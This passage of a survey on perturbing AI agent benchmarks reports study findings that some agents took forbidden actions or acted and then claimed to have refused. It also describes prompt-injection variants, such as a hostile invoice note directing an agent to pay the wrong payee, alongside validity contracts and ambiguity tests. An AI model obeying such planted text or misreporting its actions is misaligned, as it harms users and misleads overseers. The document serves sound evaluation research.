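Suh and colleagues then reviewed the variants by hand and removed infeasible ones. They also required that one of their two base agents had solved the original task at least once. This left 40 parameter families and 35 starting-state families, most with three variants each. The requirement of one success can't explain most of the fall from 332 to 35, since the agent based on Claude Opus 5 completed 74.1% of OSWorld tasks in an average run. Either the manual review rejected most of the starting-state variants, which would mean that closed windows and stray dialog boxes are harder to set up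 properly than they sound, or Suh and colleagues attempted only some of the eligible tasks.

### Changing the environment with a program

The simplest programmed change is an edit to a settings file. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small applications, including a calendar, whose content and appearance are set in such files. A tester can fill the calendar with events, translate it into German or give it a dark theme without changing the request. Each copy runs on a single processor and uses less than 10 MB of memory, while a full copy of a website can need more than 100 GB.

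In one study, seven agents attempted 15 simple tasks in eight versions, for more than 10,000 runs in all. The average success of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. The published comparison leaves out tasks that an agent failed in every version, which widens such ranges.

A settings file is less suitable for adding or removing tools, because other parts of the environment may depend on them. For example, if a tester removes the calendar tool that lists a range of dates, an agent asked to find a free morning next week can still look up each day separately. If the tester also removes the single-day tool, the agent can no longer find an answer, but the grader still requires one.

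Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, record such dependencies in a graph. Each point in the graph is a type of information, such as a user's ID or an order number. An arrow from one point to another means that the two are related in the data or that a tool can get the second from the first. The graph therefore shows what an agent can find out and how.

Their system, ProEvolve, changes the graph first and the software afterwards. A language model proposes one of three operations:

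- An addition brings in a new capability with everything it needs. Support for paying in instalments, for example, requires new financing records, rules on who is eligible and tools for the checkout.
- A shortcut adds a tool that replaces several steps, such as one that goes straight from a customer to their past purchases.
- A withdrawal removes tools or data and, where the task requires it, leaves another valid route open.

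The system then rewrites the data formats, the tools and their tests to match the new graph, and discards versions with faulty tools. If a tester added meeting rooms to the calendar, the graph would gain a point for rooms, an arrow from meetings to rooms and a tool for reserving rooms. The system would then update the stored data and the tests to match.

ProEvolve also creates tasks from the graph. It picks a connected part, writes a goal that this part can satisfy, and fills the database with the records needed for the goal. It then works through a known solution and notes what the user should ask at each stage and which facts the agent must find before the next stage. The grader checks for these facts regardless of which tools supplied them, so it still works after a tool is renamed or replaced by a shortcut.

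Li and colleagues applied the method to an online shop with 51 tools and, on a smaller scale, to airline booking. Each sequence starts with the original environment and changes it three times, first with an addition, then a shortcut, then a withdrawal. Fifty sequences gave 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and five gave 20 versions of the airline with 300 tasks. These totals count the original once per sequence, so only 150 shop versions and 15 airline versions are changed. Li and colleagues found no faults in the tool code of 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions, which for the airline corresponds to 13 of the 15 changed versions.

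GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% after the shortcut and 45% after the withdrawal. Li and colleagues compare each version with the original, so they attribute an 11-point loss to the withdrawal. But the last version also contains the addition and the shortcut, so the version just before it is a better comparison. Compared with that version, GPT-5 lost 32 points, and all five models did worse, by 3 to 32 points.

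The graph keeps the environment consistent, but each version has its own tasks, so even this comparison may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. To isolate the change in tools, a tester could reuse original tasks whose goals are still reachable in the new graph.

### Faults inserted during a run

Some perturbations depend on what the agent does, so the tester cannot write them into the task beforehand. Instead, the tester places a layer of software between the agent and its tools and gives that layer a schedule of faults. For the calendar task, the layer might return a timeout the first time the agent calls the booking tool. Everything looks normal until then, and the original grader still applies.

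The tester has to decide whether the booking went through before the timeout. If it did, an agent that retries will create a second entry, so a careful agent should check the calendar first. If it did not, retrying is correct. The error message can be the same in both cases.

Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, show how to match perturbed runs closely with clean ones. In their benchmark, a model directs one to three simulated robots in jobs such as sorting, making coffee and delivering goods. They wrote 99 task specifications and ran each under two to five conditions:

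- The clean condition has no disruption.
- In a mission update, the user's rules, assignments or preferences change partway through.
- In stochastic execution, robot actions can fail and the detection system can miss objects.
- In an interruption, the agent has to suspend a goal and return to it later.
- The combined condition puts several of these into one run.

Each of the 418 combinations of specification and condition comes in three wordings, which also change the names or descriptions of objects, robots and skills, for a total of 1,254 runs. A condition that disturbs only the execution has the same starting state, instructions and names as the clean run and differs only by a fixed list of errors. These errors affect the simulated world as well as the messages, so after a failed grasp, the object is still where it was.

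Agents can encounter different faults even when the schedule is fixed, because an error occurs only if the agent reaches the right stage and uses a skill to which the error applies. An agent that gets stuck early therefore avoids the later errors. Among the tasks an agent completes in clean form, Bernat and colleagues also report how many it still completes under each condition. This helps because an agent that finished the clean task has shown that it can reach every stage.

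To limit costs, the two frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Robotics ER 2, were tested on a subset of 215 runs that uses only one of the benchmark's three wordings. The results therefore don't yet show how sensitive these two models are to names and phrasing.

### Realism against control

Artificial environments are the easiest to control, but they omit features of real systems. *ToolRobustBench* has no logins, rate limits or lasting side effects. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the OpenApps applications lack some functions of commercial software, and that their template tasks have no separate automatic validation.

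Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) generated the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* from 121 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software. In 88% of the tasks, the agent reads live data, so a model's score could depend on the day of the test. To make runs comparable, they graded agents on recordings of the servers' responses. But a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so an agent can fail just because its valid route to the goal wasn't recorded.

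The artificial version is usually better for diagnosing a particular weakness, because the tester knows exactly what changed. A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its own calendar will learn more from recordings of that calendar, even if the recordings leave out some valid routes.

### One change or several

Failures are easier to explain when a variant has only one change, but real problems often occur together. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes, with 16 variants per model, pair and strength. At medium strength, the models succeeded on 44.8% of the combined variants, compared with 62.1% under the more harmful change of each pair alone. At heavy strength, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%.

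Zheng and colleagues conclude that single-change results do not predict what happens when changes interact. Some of the extra loss comes simply from having two changes, though. If the two changes in a pair caused failures independently, their separate averages would imply a combined success rate of about 56% at medium strength and 22% at heavy strength. The medium result suggests that the changes made each other worse, but the heavy result is close to what independent failures would produce. The five pairs were also selected to exclude combinations that almost no model could solve.

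Some perturbations can't sensibly be combined. If the calendar lookup times out, for example, there is no list of meetings for a second perturbation to corrupt. Testing each perturbation alone first, and then a few pairs that could plausibly occur together, avoids most such conflicts and provides a baseline for the combined scores.

### Whether a model favours itself

A model may also find variants it wrote itself easier, because it may handle its own phrasing and habits better than those of other models. Some evidence for this comes from test material that models wrote from scratch. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that, in machine translation, each model ranked itself higher than its peers ranked it when it supplied both the test set and the evaluation. *Silencer* (2025) finds a similar bias when models generate mathematics and language questions.

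Evidence from agent tasks is more reassuring. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński and colleagues used several families of models to write the tasks. On average, a model did only 0.5 percentage points better on tasks from its own family, but glm-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, and gpt-5.4-mini had a gap of 28.2 points. When the researchers removed each model's own-family tasks, the ranking of the 24 models barely changed, although glm-5.1 dropped from second place to third.

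None of this work tests edits to existing tasks, where the writer has less freedom because the goal is already set. The closest evidence is from AgentDiff, where rewordings written by Qwen seem to have disrupted the Qwen models more than the others. This is the opposite of what favouritism would produce, though the Qwen models may simply have been weaker.

One possible remedy is to have a second model paraphrase the text, but *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* warns that this could introduce the second model's bias instead. Testers who use several writers and record which one produced each variant can at least repeat Kamiński and colleagues' check.

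### Fixed variants or fresh ones

A published set of variants lets different teams compare agents on identical tasks, and people can correct its errors over time. It can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass a variant because they have already seen it. Generating new variants for each evaluation reduces that risk, but every new batch needs checking. Kamiński and colleagues designed *DynamicMCPBench* as a pipeline that others can run on their own servers. It discards about a quarter of the task specifications it generates, because the successful run behind each discarded specification does not meet that specification's own requirements.

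Rules and templates let testers both recreate old variants and produce new ones. If the generator's random choices are set by a recorded starting number, called a seed, anyone can recreate a batch exactly, and a new seed gives new dates and topics for the calendar task. Model-written edits are harder to recreate because the same prompt can produce different text and providers withdraw old models, so testers have to save the variants themselves. With any method, some tasks in a new batch will be easier than the old ones by chance, so results from different batches are not directly comparable.

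## Checking that a variant is still the same task

An edit can turn a seed task into a different task, and an agent's result on the new task is no evidence of how robust it is on the old one. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, illustrate this with an agent that has to pay an invoice. The invoice names a supplier, payee A, and a tester might make any of these changes:

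- Add a note to the invoice that tells the agent to pay payee B. The correct payee is still A, so an agent that pays B has made a mistake.
- Replace payee A with payee B in the invoice record. This edit is smaller than the note, but B is now the correct payee, and an agent that pays B has done its job.
- Disable the usual payment route and leave an approved backup open. The agent still has to pay A, but it needs a different plan.

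Suppose the tester scores all three variants by whether the money reaches A. An agent that pays B fails both the variant with the note and the one with the changed record, although only the note misled it. If the tester also discards every variant on which the usual steps no longer work, the results omit the variant with the disabled route, even though it was a fair test.

A variant is valid if it is still a fair test of what the seed task tested. Validity doesn't depend on what an agent does with the variant, so a tester can determine whether the variant is valid before running any agent.

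### A contract for the invoice

Shahriyar and colleagues propose writing down what defines a task in an "executable task contract" that a program can check. The contract for the invoice protects the amount, the currency and the link between the invoice and payee A. It accepts both payment routes and allows edits only to the note field.

A variant is valid if it passes four checks:

- K, well formed: the record still has its required fields, and the software can load it.
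- L, permitted edit: the change affects only what the contract allows testers to change.
- S, same task: the protected facts, the protected relations and the authorised outcome are what they were in the seed task.
- F, feasible: at least one accepted plan still reaches that outcome.

If z is the seed task and z′ the variant, the rule is

Valid(z → z′) = K(z, z′) ∧ L(z, z′) ∧ S(z, z′) ∧ F(z, z′)

where ∧ means "and". S holds when P(z′) = P(z), R(z′) = R(z) and Q(z′) is equivalent to Q(z). Here P stands for the protected facts, such as the amount, R for the protected relations, such as which payee the invoice names, and Q for the authorised outcome. F holds when some accepted plan, run on z′, reaches Q(z). Because F uses the outcome of the seed task, a variant cannot become feasible by accepting an easier result. (Some variants put the original goal out of reach on purpose, and those need a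 different definition of success.)

The hostile note passes every check. The record still loads, only the note field has changed, and the amount, currency and payee are the same. Either route can still pay A. The next table shows whether other changes to the invoice pass when the contract permits edits to the payment routes as well as the note.

| Change to the invoice task | A check it fails | Valid? |
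|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in the note field | None | Yes |
| Main route disabled, backup open | None | Yes |
| Instruction placed in a field that testers may not edit | L | No |
| Payee changed from A to B | S | No |
| Required field deleted | K | No |
| Both routes disabled | F | No |

Disabling the main route would fail L under the original contract, which allows edits only to the note. The task would still be the same and feasible, but the variant would fall outside what the tester set out to study.

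The program checks feasibility by building the correct payment from the trusted record and confirming that the payment tool's fixed format accepts it. The program takes no values from the note, so hostile text there cannot influence the check.

### Similar text is not the same task

Writing a contract takes work, so testers often accept any variant whose text stays close to the original. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. The tester sets a maximum distance from the original and rejects every variant beyond it.

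Shahriyar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 64 test tasks involving email, payments, calendars and access control. Each task came in 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes, two edits that changed the task (such as a swapped payee) and two that deleted a required field. This gave 1,792 instances. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters attempted every instance under two prompts, one of which included a warning that notes in records are untrusted. The researchers stored all 14,336 runs and scored the same runs under each validity rule, so scores differ only because the rules count different variants.

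Each threshold is the distance that 95% of harmless edits stayed within on 32 tasks separate from the test tasks. The table shows how many variants of the test tasks passed, using one of the two distance measures tried.

| Embedding model | Harmless edits (832) | Valid hostile notes (640) | Task-changing edits (128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 804 | 450 (70%) | 128 (100%) |
| E5 | 800 | 352 (55%) | 96 (75%) |
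| BGE | 813 | 484 (76%) | 127 (99%) |
| MPNet | 792 | 350 (55%) | 112 (88%) |

With every embedding model, a larger share of the invalid variants passed than of the valid hostile ones. A hostile note adds text to the record, which can move its embedding far from the original, while a swapped payee changes only a name. The distance reflects how much the text changed, not whether the change matters to the task. A stricter threshold does not solve this. One stricter setting for MiniLM rejected all 640 hostile notes but still accepted 32 of the 128 task-changing edits.

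Shahriyar and colleagues also prove a condition that a threshold must meet to protect a fact such as the payee. In any chain of invoices where each is within the threshold of the next, all the invoices must name the same payee. If a chain connects an invoice naming payee A to one naming payee B, the payee must change between two neighboring invoices, and the threshold accepts that change. An embedding trained to separate payees could meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect ordinary embeddings to.

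### What invalid variants did to the scores

The next table shows how many of the 64 tasks had at least one successful attack. These results use the prompt without the warning and a MiniLM threshold with the other distance measure. That threshold accepted only 273 of the 640 hostile notes.

| Model | Threshold only | Threshold and contract | Contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
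| Mistral | 64 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Granite | 64 | 46 | 61 |

Mistral is vulnerable on all 64 tasks by the threshold alone, but on only 26 when variants that fail the contract are excluded. On the other 38, every attack counted as successful used an edit that changed the task. The scoring treats an agent that follows the altered record in these variants as a victim of the attack.

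However, 26 underestimates Mistral's weakness, because the threshold still excludes 367 valid hostile notes. With the contract alone, the count is 48 tasks. The threshold made Mistral look vulnerable on 16 tasks where no valid attack had succeeded, and combining it with the contract left out 22 tasks where one had succeeded.

Qwen2.5 scores 64 under every rule, but the threshold distorted its results too. With the distance measure from the earlier comparison, 334 of 578 attack runs succeeded under the threshold. Removing the task-changing edits left 206 successes in 450 runs, which lowered the success rate from 58% to 46%. The task count stayed at 64 because each of those tasks still had at least one valid successful attack.

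These errors are large partly because Shahriyar and colleagues added two task-changing edits to the pool for every task. A generator that never changed the payee would not have inflated Mistral's count. The study shows how far invalid variants can distort a score but does not estimate how often they do.

A much simpler rule, banning edits outside the note field, would also have excluded all the swapped payees, because each swap changes something other than the note. Shahriyar and colleagues report that dropping any one check did not change which variants were accepted in this study. The evidence that the checks catch different problems comes from smaller tests with a wider range of edits.

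Restricting edits to certain fields preserves the task only if those fields contain nothing that defines it. In AgentDojo, testers insert the attacker's instructions at marked points. One of those points in the Slack tasks is also a channel's identifier, so adding text there changes which channel the tools address. When Shahriyar and colleagues added text at every marked point, the saved solutions failed in 40 of 132 cases. When they protected the identifier, all the saved solutions worked.

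### What other checks can prove

Most testers check variants without a contract, and their methods provide different kinds of evidence.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a known solution | One plan still gets a passing grade | Whether the goal has changed, and whether an agent could find the plan |
| Let an agent try with hints | An agent can finish the task with that help | Whether an agent without hints has enough information |
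| Let an agent try with only what a tested agent sees | An agent can find a solution for itself | Whether this is still the same task |
| Ask a second language model | The model found no change in meaning | Changes that the model overlooks |
| Ask people to compare the two versions | Readers consider the requests equivalent | Faults in the tools, the starting state or the grader |

### Rerunning a saved solution

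Without using an agent, Shahriyar and colleagues tested reruns on 16 small tasks, each with a main route and an approved backup. The tasks were simple enough for a program to search every possible plan and establish for certain whether each variant was feasible.

| Version of the task | Cases | Saved solution works | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 | 16 |
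| Main route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Main route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient also accepted | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The saved solution failed on 32 valid variants because it used a route that had closed or changed its name. It also worked on 16 invalid variants, which would accept a result with an extra recipient even though the seed task would not. The saved solution still sent everything to the right place, so rerunning it did not reveal that the goal had become looser.

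If the saved solution is rerun on a variant and reaches the original outcome, this proves that the task is still feasible, as long as the solution is still an accepted one. If the rerun fails, the task may still be solvable with different steps, so a tester who discards every such variant will lose many of those that require an agent to adapt.

Rerunning the known solution is more informative when the edits leave the task intact. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made variants of hacking exercises by editing the program under attack in ways that do not change its behaviour, such as adding a loop whose condition is never true. They then ran the known solution on each variant. The design of the edits is the reason to believe the task is the same, and the rerun helps catch mistakes in the software that makes the edits.

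This check depends on working solutions. Honarvar and colleagues had to drop some exercises because the published solution had a bug or because there was no solution that a program could run.

### Whether an agent could find the solution

A task can have a working solution that no agent could discover. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) warns that a reference solution that passes the scoring script is not enough evidence that an agent could solve the task from what it sees. The person or model that wrote the solution knows the answer and may have used information the agent cannot obtain.

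Suppose a tester disables the main payment route and the backup needs an access code. A saved solution that contains the code will work every time. But if the code does not appear in the invoice, the tool descriptions or the tool outputs, an agent has no way to pay, and the results will show its failure as a lack of robustness.

Guo and colleagues use language models to write new hacking tasks rather than variants of old ones, but they face the same problem. An agent tries each task, and if it falls short, other agents review its steps and the code of the service it attacked to separate faults in the environment from limits in the agent's ability. They judge whether the agent could have obtained the information it needed, and whether service errors or inconsistent answers stopped it. Human reviewers then check the findings and decide whether to keep the task.

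*HERA* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a separate agent attempts each new task using only the public instruction, the tool definitions and the tools' output. If it succeeds, the recorded run shows that the task can be completed with the information a tested agent would have. The grading rules exist before the attempt, so nobody can fit them to that agent's answer. The pipeline then replays the run from the starting state and reviews the task's meaning.

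If the agent fails a variant, the variant may be impossible or merely difficult. Discarding every variant the agent fails would remove the hardest ones, and the rest would make tested agents look more robust than they are.

Hints reduce that loss. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate customer-service tasks and check each one with an agent that receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details blanked out. The agent still has to work out the order and get the missing details from the simulated user or the database.

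They measured the reliability of this check on existing τ²-bench tasks for which a corrected edition was available. A task counted as valid if the correctors had left it unchanged, and as invalid if they had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction. Precision is the share of passed tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that pass.

| Domain | Tasks | Invalid tasks | Precision | Recall |
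|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Retail | 86 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but most of these tasks were valid to begin with, which makes high precision easier to reach. The retail figures imply that two of the nine invalid retail tasks passed. Over both domains, about 12% of invalid tasks and 80% of valid ones passed. At these rates, if a generator produced equal numbers of valid and invalid tasks, roughly one in eight passing tasks would be invalid. That estimate is very rough because the test included only 17 invalid tasks.

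They also read all 15 of their own tasks that no tested agent had solved, and found every one valid. This precaution takes little work for any set of variants, since an impossible task will usually be among those that no agent solves.

### Testing the grader with wrong answers

A correct solution that passes shows only that the grader accepts one right result. A grader that accepts everything would also accept that solution.

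*Veritas* (2026) reports a fuller check of the graders in τ²-bench. Each grader received the reference solution, other correct runs, near-misses (runs that almost reach the right result) and an empty run, in which the agent did nothing. On 89 tasks, the grader accepted all the correct runs and rejected all the wrong ones. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. On another 23, it gave the empty run full marks.

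This weakness is more serious in perturbed runs. If an agent gives up because a tool is disabled, a grader that rewards inaction records a success, and the agent appears to have withstood the fault. To check for this, the tester can quickly run the grader on an empty attempt and a few deliberately wrong ones for each seed task before making any variants.

### Judging whether a rewording keeps the meaning

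Contracts are of little use for the most common perturbation, a reworded request. Although a program can compare the payee in two records, it cannot in general decide whether two sentences ask for the same thing. Shahriyar and colleagues kept the user's request fixed throughout their main experiments. Testers check rewordings with a second language model, human readers, or both.

According to Xu and colleagues, the second model in AgentPerturb, which takes no part in writing the variants, checks that only one target has changed, the goal is the same, the task can still be solved and the variant still runs. If any check fails, the pipeline rejects the variant and generates another. These checks resemble the ones in a contract, but the model judges whether the goal and solvability are preserved without comparing the variant with a list of protected facts.

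Automatic checks have agreed closely with human judgements where researchers have compared the two. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators compared 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. In *Brittlebench* (2026), human annotators and GPT-4o agreed on 94% of the perturbed questions they compared.

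Both results are for questions, not agent tasks, and neither shows that a model can spot a bad variant. The annotators in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* judged only rewordings that the pipeline had kept, so their verdicts give little idea of how many sound ones it discarded. In *Brittlebench*, the model found only five failures among 2,400 samples, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with it on only those five. A better test would mix in variants with known faults, such as a swapped payee or an added guest, and count how many the judge catches.

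Human review of an agent benchmark found a similar rate of faulty rewordings. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators compared 328 paraphrased instructions with the originals, a 5% sample covering all 29 paraphrase types. They did not know which answer would favour the benchmark. In the end, 319 of the 328 (97.3%) counted as the same task. None of the paraphrases changed the action or the goal state, and the remaining risk was in word choice.

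If the sample is representative, about 180 of the 6,554 paraphrases change the task. That share is small, but the effects researchers look for can be small too. In AgentRobustBench, for example, typos and paraphrases caused drops of less than 5 percentage points. If 3% of the variants in a test like that had become different tasks, they could account for up to 3 of those points.

People can also miss faults that don't show in the text. An annotator who compares two requests to book a meeting will not notice that the booking tool has stopped working or that the grader still checks for the old date. Human review therefore needs to be combined with a test that runs the task.

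### Where contracts fall short

Someone has to write a contract for every task or family of tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. The contracts for its 555 business-software tasks grade what agents do rather than check variants, but writing them is similar. They contain 648 specifications of the arguments agents should pass to tools, spread over 493 tasks. Only 45 tasks have a check that protected parts of the final state are unchanged, so testers who wanted to perturb the other tasks would have to decide what must stay fixed.

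The verdicts also depend on which parts of the task the contract is written to protect. Shahriyar and colleagues applied three contracts to the same 192 variants of their small tasks. The strictest accepted only the main route and passed 64 variants. The second accepted either route and passed 80. The third also accepted either route but, by design, did not check the recipient. It passed 128, including 48 in which the recipient had changed or an extra one had been added.

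A tester can reasonably accept or refuse a backup route, as long as they report the choice. Leaving the recipient out of the contract is an error that the program applying the contract cannot detect. Other people can still see the omission by reading the contract, which they could not do if the tester had relied on a similarity score.

A valid variant may also test less than it seems to, because the agent may never come across the change. In the main AgentDojo experiment, the tools returned the inserted text in only 1,089 of 2,592 hostile runs. The agent never saw the attack in the other 58%, so those runs are no evidence that it can resist hostile text it has read.

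Contracts work best for payments, bookings and access rights, because the facts that define these tasks are already recorded. Open-ended requests are harder. If a user asks for a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner, a contract can protect the guests' budgets and addresses, but it is less clear whether it should also protect one guest's remark about disliking noise, or the order in which the user mentioned their preferences. Nobody can list every such detail in advance, and Shahriyar and colleagues accept that tasks like this may need clarification from the user or human judgement. A tester could still write a contract for the budgets and addresses and have people review the rest.

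## Variants in which the right response changes

Testers design some variants to fail the feasibility check. If a tester deletes the time from the calendar request, so that it reads "Book a meeting about 'Review' on 2026-01-01", the agent can't know when to book and should ask. If the tester removes the booking tool instead, no answer from the user will help, and the agent should report that it can't make the booking.

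The seed task's grader doesn't work for either variant because it checks for a "Review" entry at 09:00. When the time is missing, it fails an agent that stops to ask and passes one that guesses 09:00. When the booking tool is missing, no agent can pass.

### A new rule for success

The right response depends on what is missing and on whether anyone can supply it. For the calendar task, the new rules might look like this:

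| Change | Right response | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Time deleted, user available | Ask for the time, then book | The entry is at the time the user gave |
| Time deleted, nobody available | Stop and say that the time is missing | The calendar is unchanged, and the final message mentions the time |
| Booking tool removed | Report that booking is impossible | The calendar is unchanged, and the final message does not claim success |

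In the first case, the simulated user should give an unusual time, such as 10:40, because an agent that guessed 9 a.m. could otherwise pass without asking.

The grader needs to check both what the agent did and what it told the user. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) checked the log of tool calls for forbidden actions and used a language model to judge the final message. It tested 17 models on tasks where the agent should have held back. In about 60% of runs, the agent held back and told the user. In 18%, it took no forbidden action but never made clear that there was a problem, and in 20% it went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refused. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

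### Why these variants need their own average

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six reduced versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each of five models in each of four scaffolds three times per version, for 20,160 runs including those on the full versions. Agents could ask questions but received no answers. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed all the original constraints.

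| Version of the request | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Both | Both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
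| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task as often as with the full request, but none of their runs succeeded because the graders still enforced restrictions that the request no longer stated. Success averaged 19.7% over the six reduced versions, but this figure counts wrong guesses, sensible pauses to ask, and breaches of unstated rules all as failures, though each would need a different fix.

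For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the full request. This estimate is generous because it assumes that any question would have brought back all the missing information, but it still shows that the results depend heavily on how a tester scores questions. Under the original scoring, a missing goal is far more harmful than an ambiguous one, while under the estimate it is slightly less harmful. Agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked questions in 26.6% of the reduced runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds, and the estimate moves NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead.

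Including goal-preserving variants in the same average makes it even harder to interpret. An agent should ask a question when a request is incomplete, but asking causes needless delay when the request has only been reworded. An agent that starts asking more often can therefore improve on incomplete requests and get worse on reworded ones while its average stays the same. AgentPerturb's overall scores have a mild form of this problem, since one of its 12 families requires the agent to ask.

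### Removing information piece by piece

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a pipeline at the data company Scale AI that turns complete requests into incomplete ones. It works in four steps:

1. A language model marks each piece of information in the request that could be removed. It classifies the piece as part of the goal (what to produce), a constraint (how to do it), an input (where the data is) or context.
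2. The model gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would suffer if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority of a piece is criticality × (1 − guessability).
3. The model rewrites the request without one or two of these pieces, using the priority scores to help choose them.
4. Agents attempt each new request several times, and the pipeline sorts the requests by the results.

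In the calendar request, the meeting time would have criticality 1 and guessability 0, so its priority would be 1, the highest possible. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might have criticality 1 and guessability 0.5, for a priority of 0.5.

The rewriting step can delete part of a request or replace it with something vaguer. One seed task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. Deleting the colour leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells", while the two vaguer versions ask for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". In a trial on about 230 candidates, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the requests with deletions in at least one of three runs, compared with 19.2% of those with vague wording such as "a specific shade" and 27.5% of those with generic wording such as "appropriate". Pu and colleagues suggest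 that agents make confident assumptions when wording is vague, but notice missing information more easily. Generic wording also causes a grading problem, because an agent that picks a suitable grey satisfies the request but fails the original grader. The released tasks use only deletions.

The last step compares the end states of the runs, where an end state is the list of checkpoints that a run passed and failed. There are four classes:

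- Outcome-critical: every run fails.
- Divergent: at least one run succeeds, but the end states differ.
- Benign: every run succeeds and reaches the same end state.
- New task: every run fails in the same way, and a language model judges that the agents did complete the shortened request as written.

Deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 creates a new task, because "find all users" makes sense on its own. Pu and colleagues discard such cases. Of 233 candidates made by deleting details from one benchmark's tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final set has 285 variants from three benchmarks.

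| Source | Kind of work | Seed tasks | Variants | Outcome-critical, divergent, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using tools on many different servers | 100 | 100 | 50, 30, 20 |
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated software company | 13 | 85 | 40, 30, 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in real software projects | 75 | 100 | 31, 34, 35 |

### Success with and without a user to ask

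The simulated user has the full request and supplies the missing details if the agent asks. Pu and colleagues tested five models, all of which have newer successors. Each cell in the next table gives three pass@3 percentages: for the full request, for the reduced request with nobody to ask, and for the reduced request with the simulated user.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
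|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100, 47, 78 | 61.5, 31.8, 38.9 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87, 39, 71 | 53.8, 29.4, 35.3 | 96, 79, 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100, 46, 72 | 53.8, 31.7, 36.5 | 93.3, 69, 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93, 44, 65 | 69.2, 31.8, 36.0 | 86.7, 73, 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 42, 74 | 61.5, 33.8, 40.3 | 88, 69, 91 |

Letting the model ask a user questions recovered about half the loss on MCP-Atlas and much less on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro, the result depended on whether the model asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs there, Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

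These scores do not show whether an agent would notice missing information unprompted, because agents that could ask questions were told in their instructions that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. Pass@3 also makes it easier for an agent to succeed by guessing.

Pu and colleagues also divided the gain in score by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points by asking 186 questions over 300 runs, while GPT-5.2 asked roughly 500 for the same gain. The number of questions depends partly on the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the instructions described the user as a busy executive and 266 when they described a supervisor waiting to help. Testers who report how often an agent asks should also report what it was told about the user's availability.

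### When agents' failures define the ambiguity

LHAW calls a missing fact outcome-critical if agents fail without it. This is easy to measure, but it makes the label depend on the agents tested as well as on the request. Without asking any questions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash solved 39% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%. GPT-5.2 was the only model that solved none. It also solved every divergent and benign variant, which is the pattern the definitions would produce if GPT-5.2's own runs had been used to set the labels.

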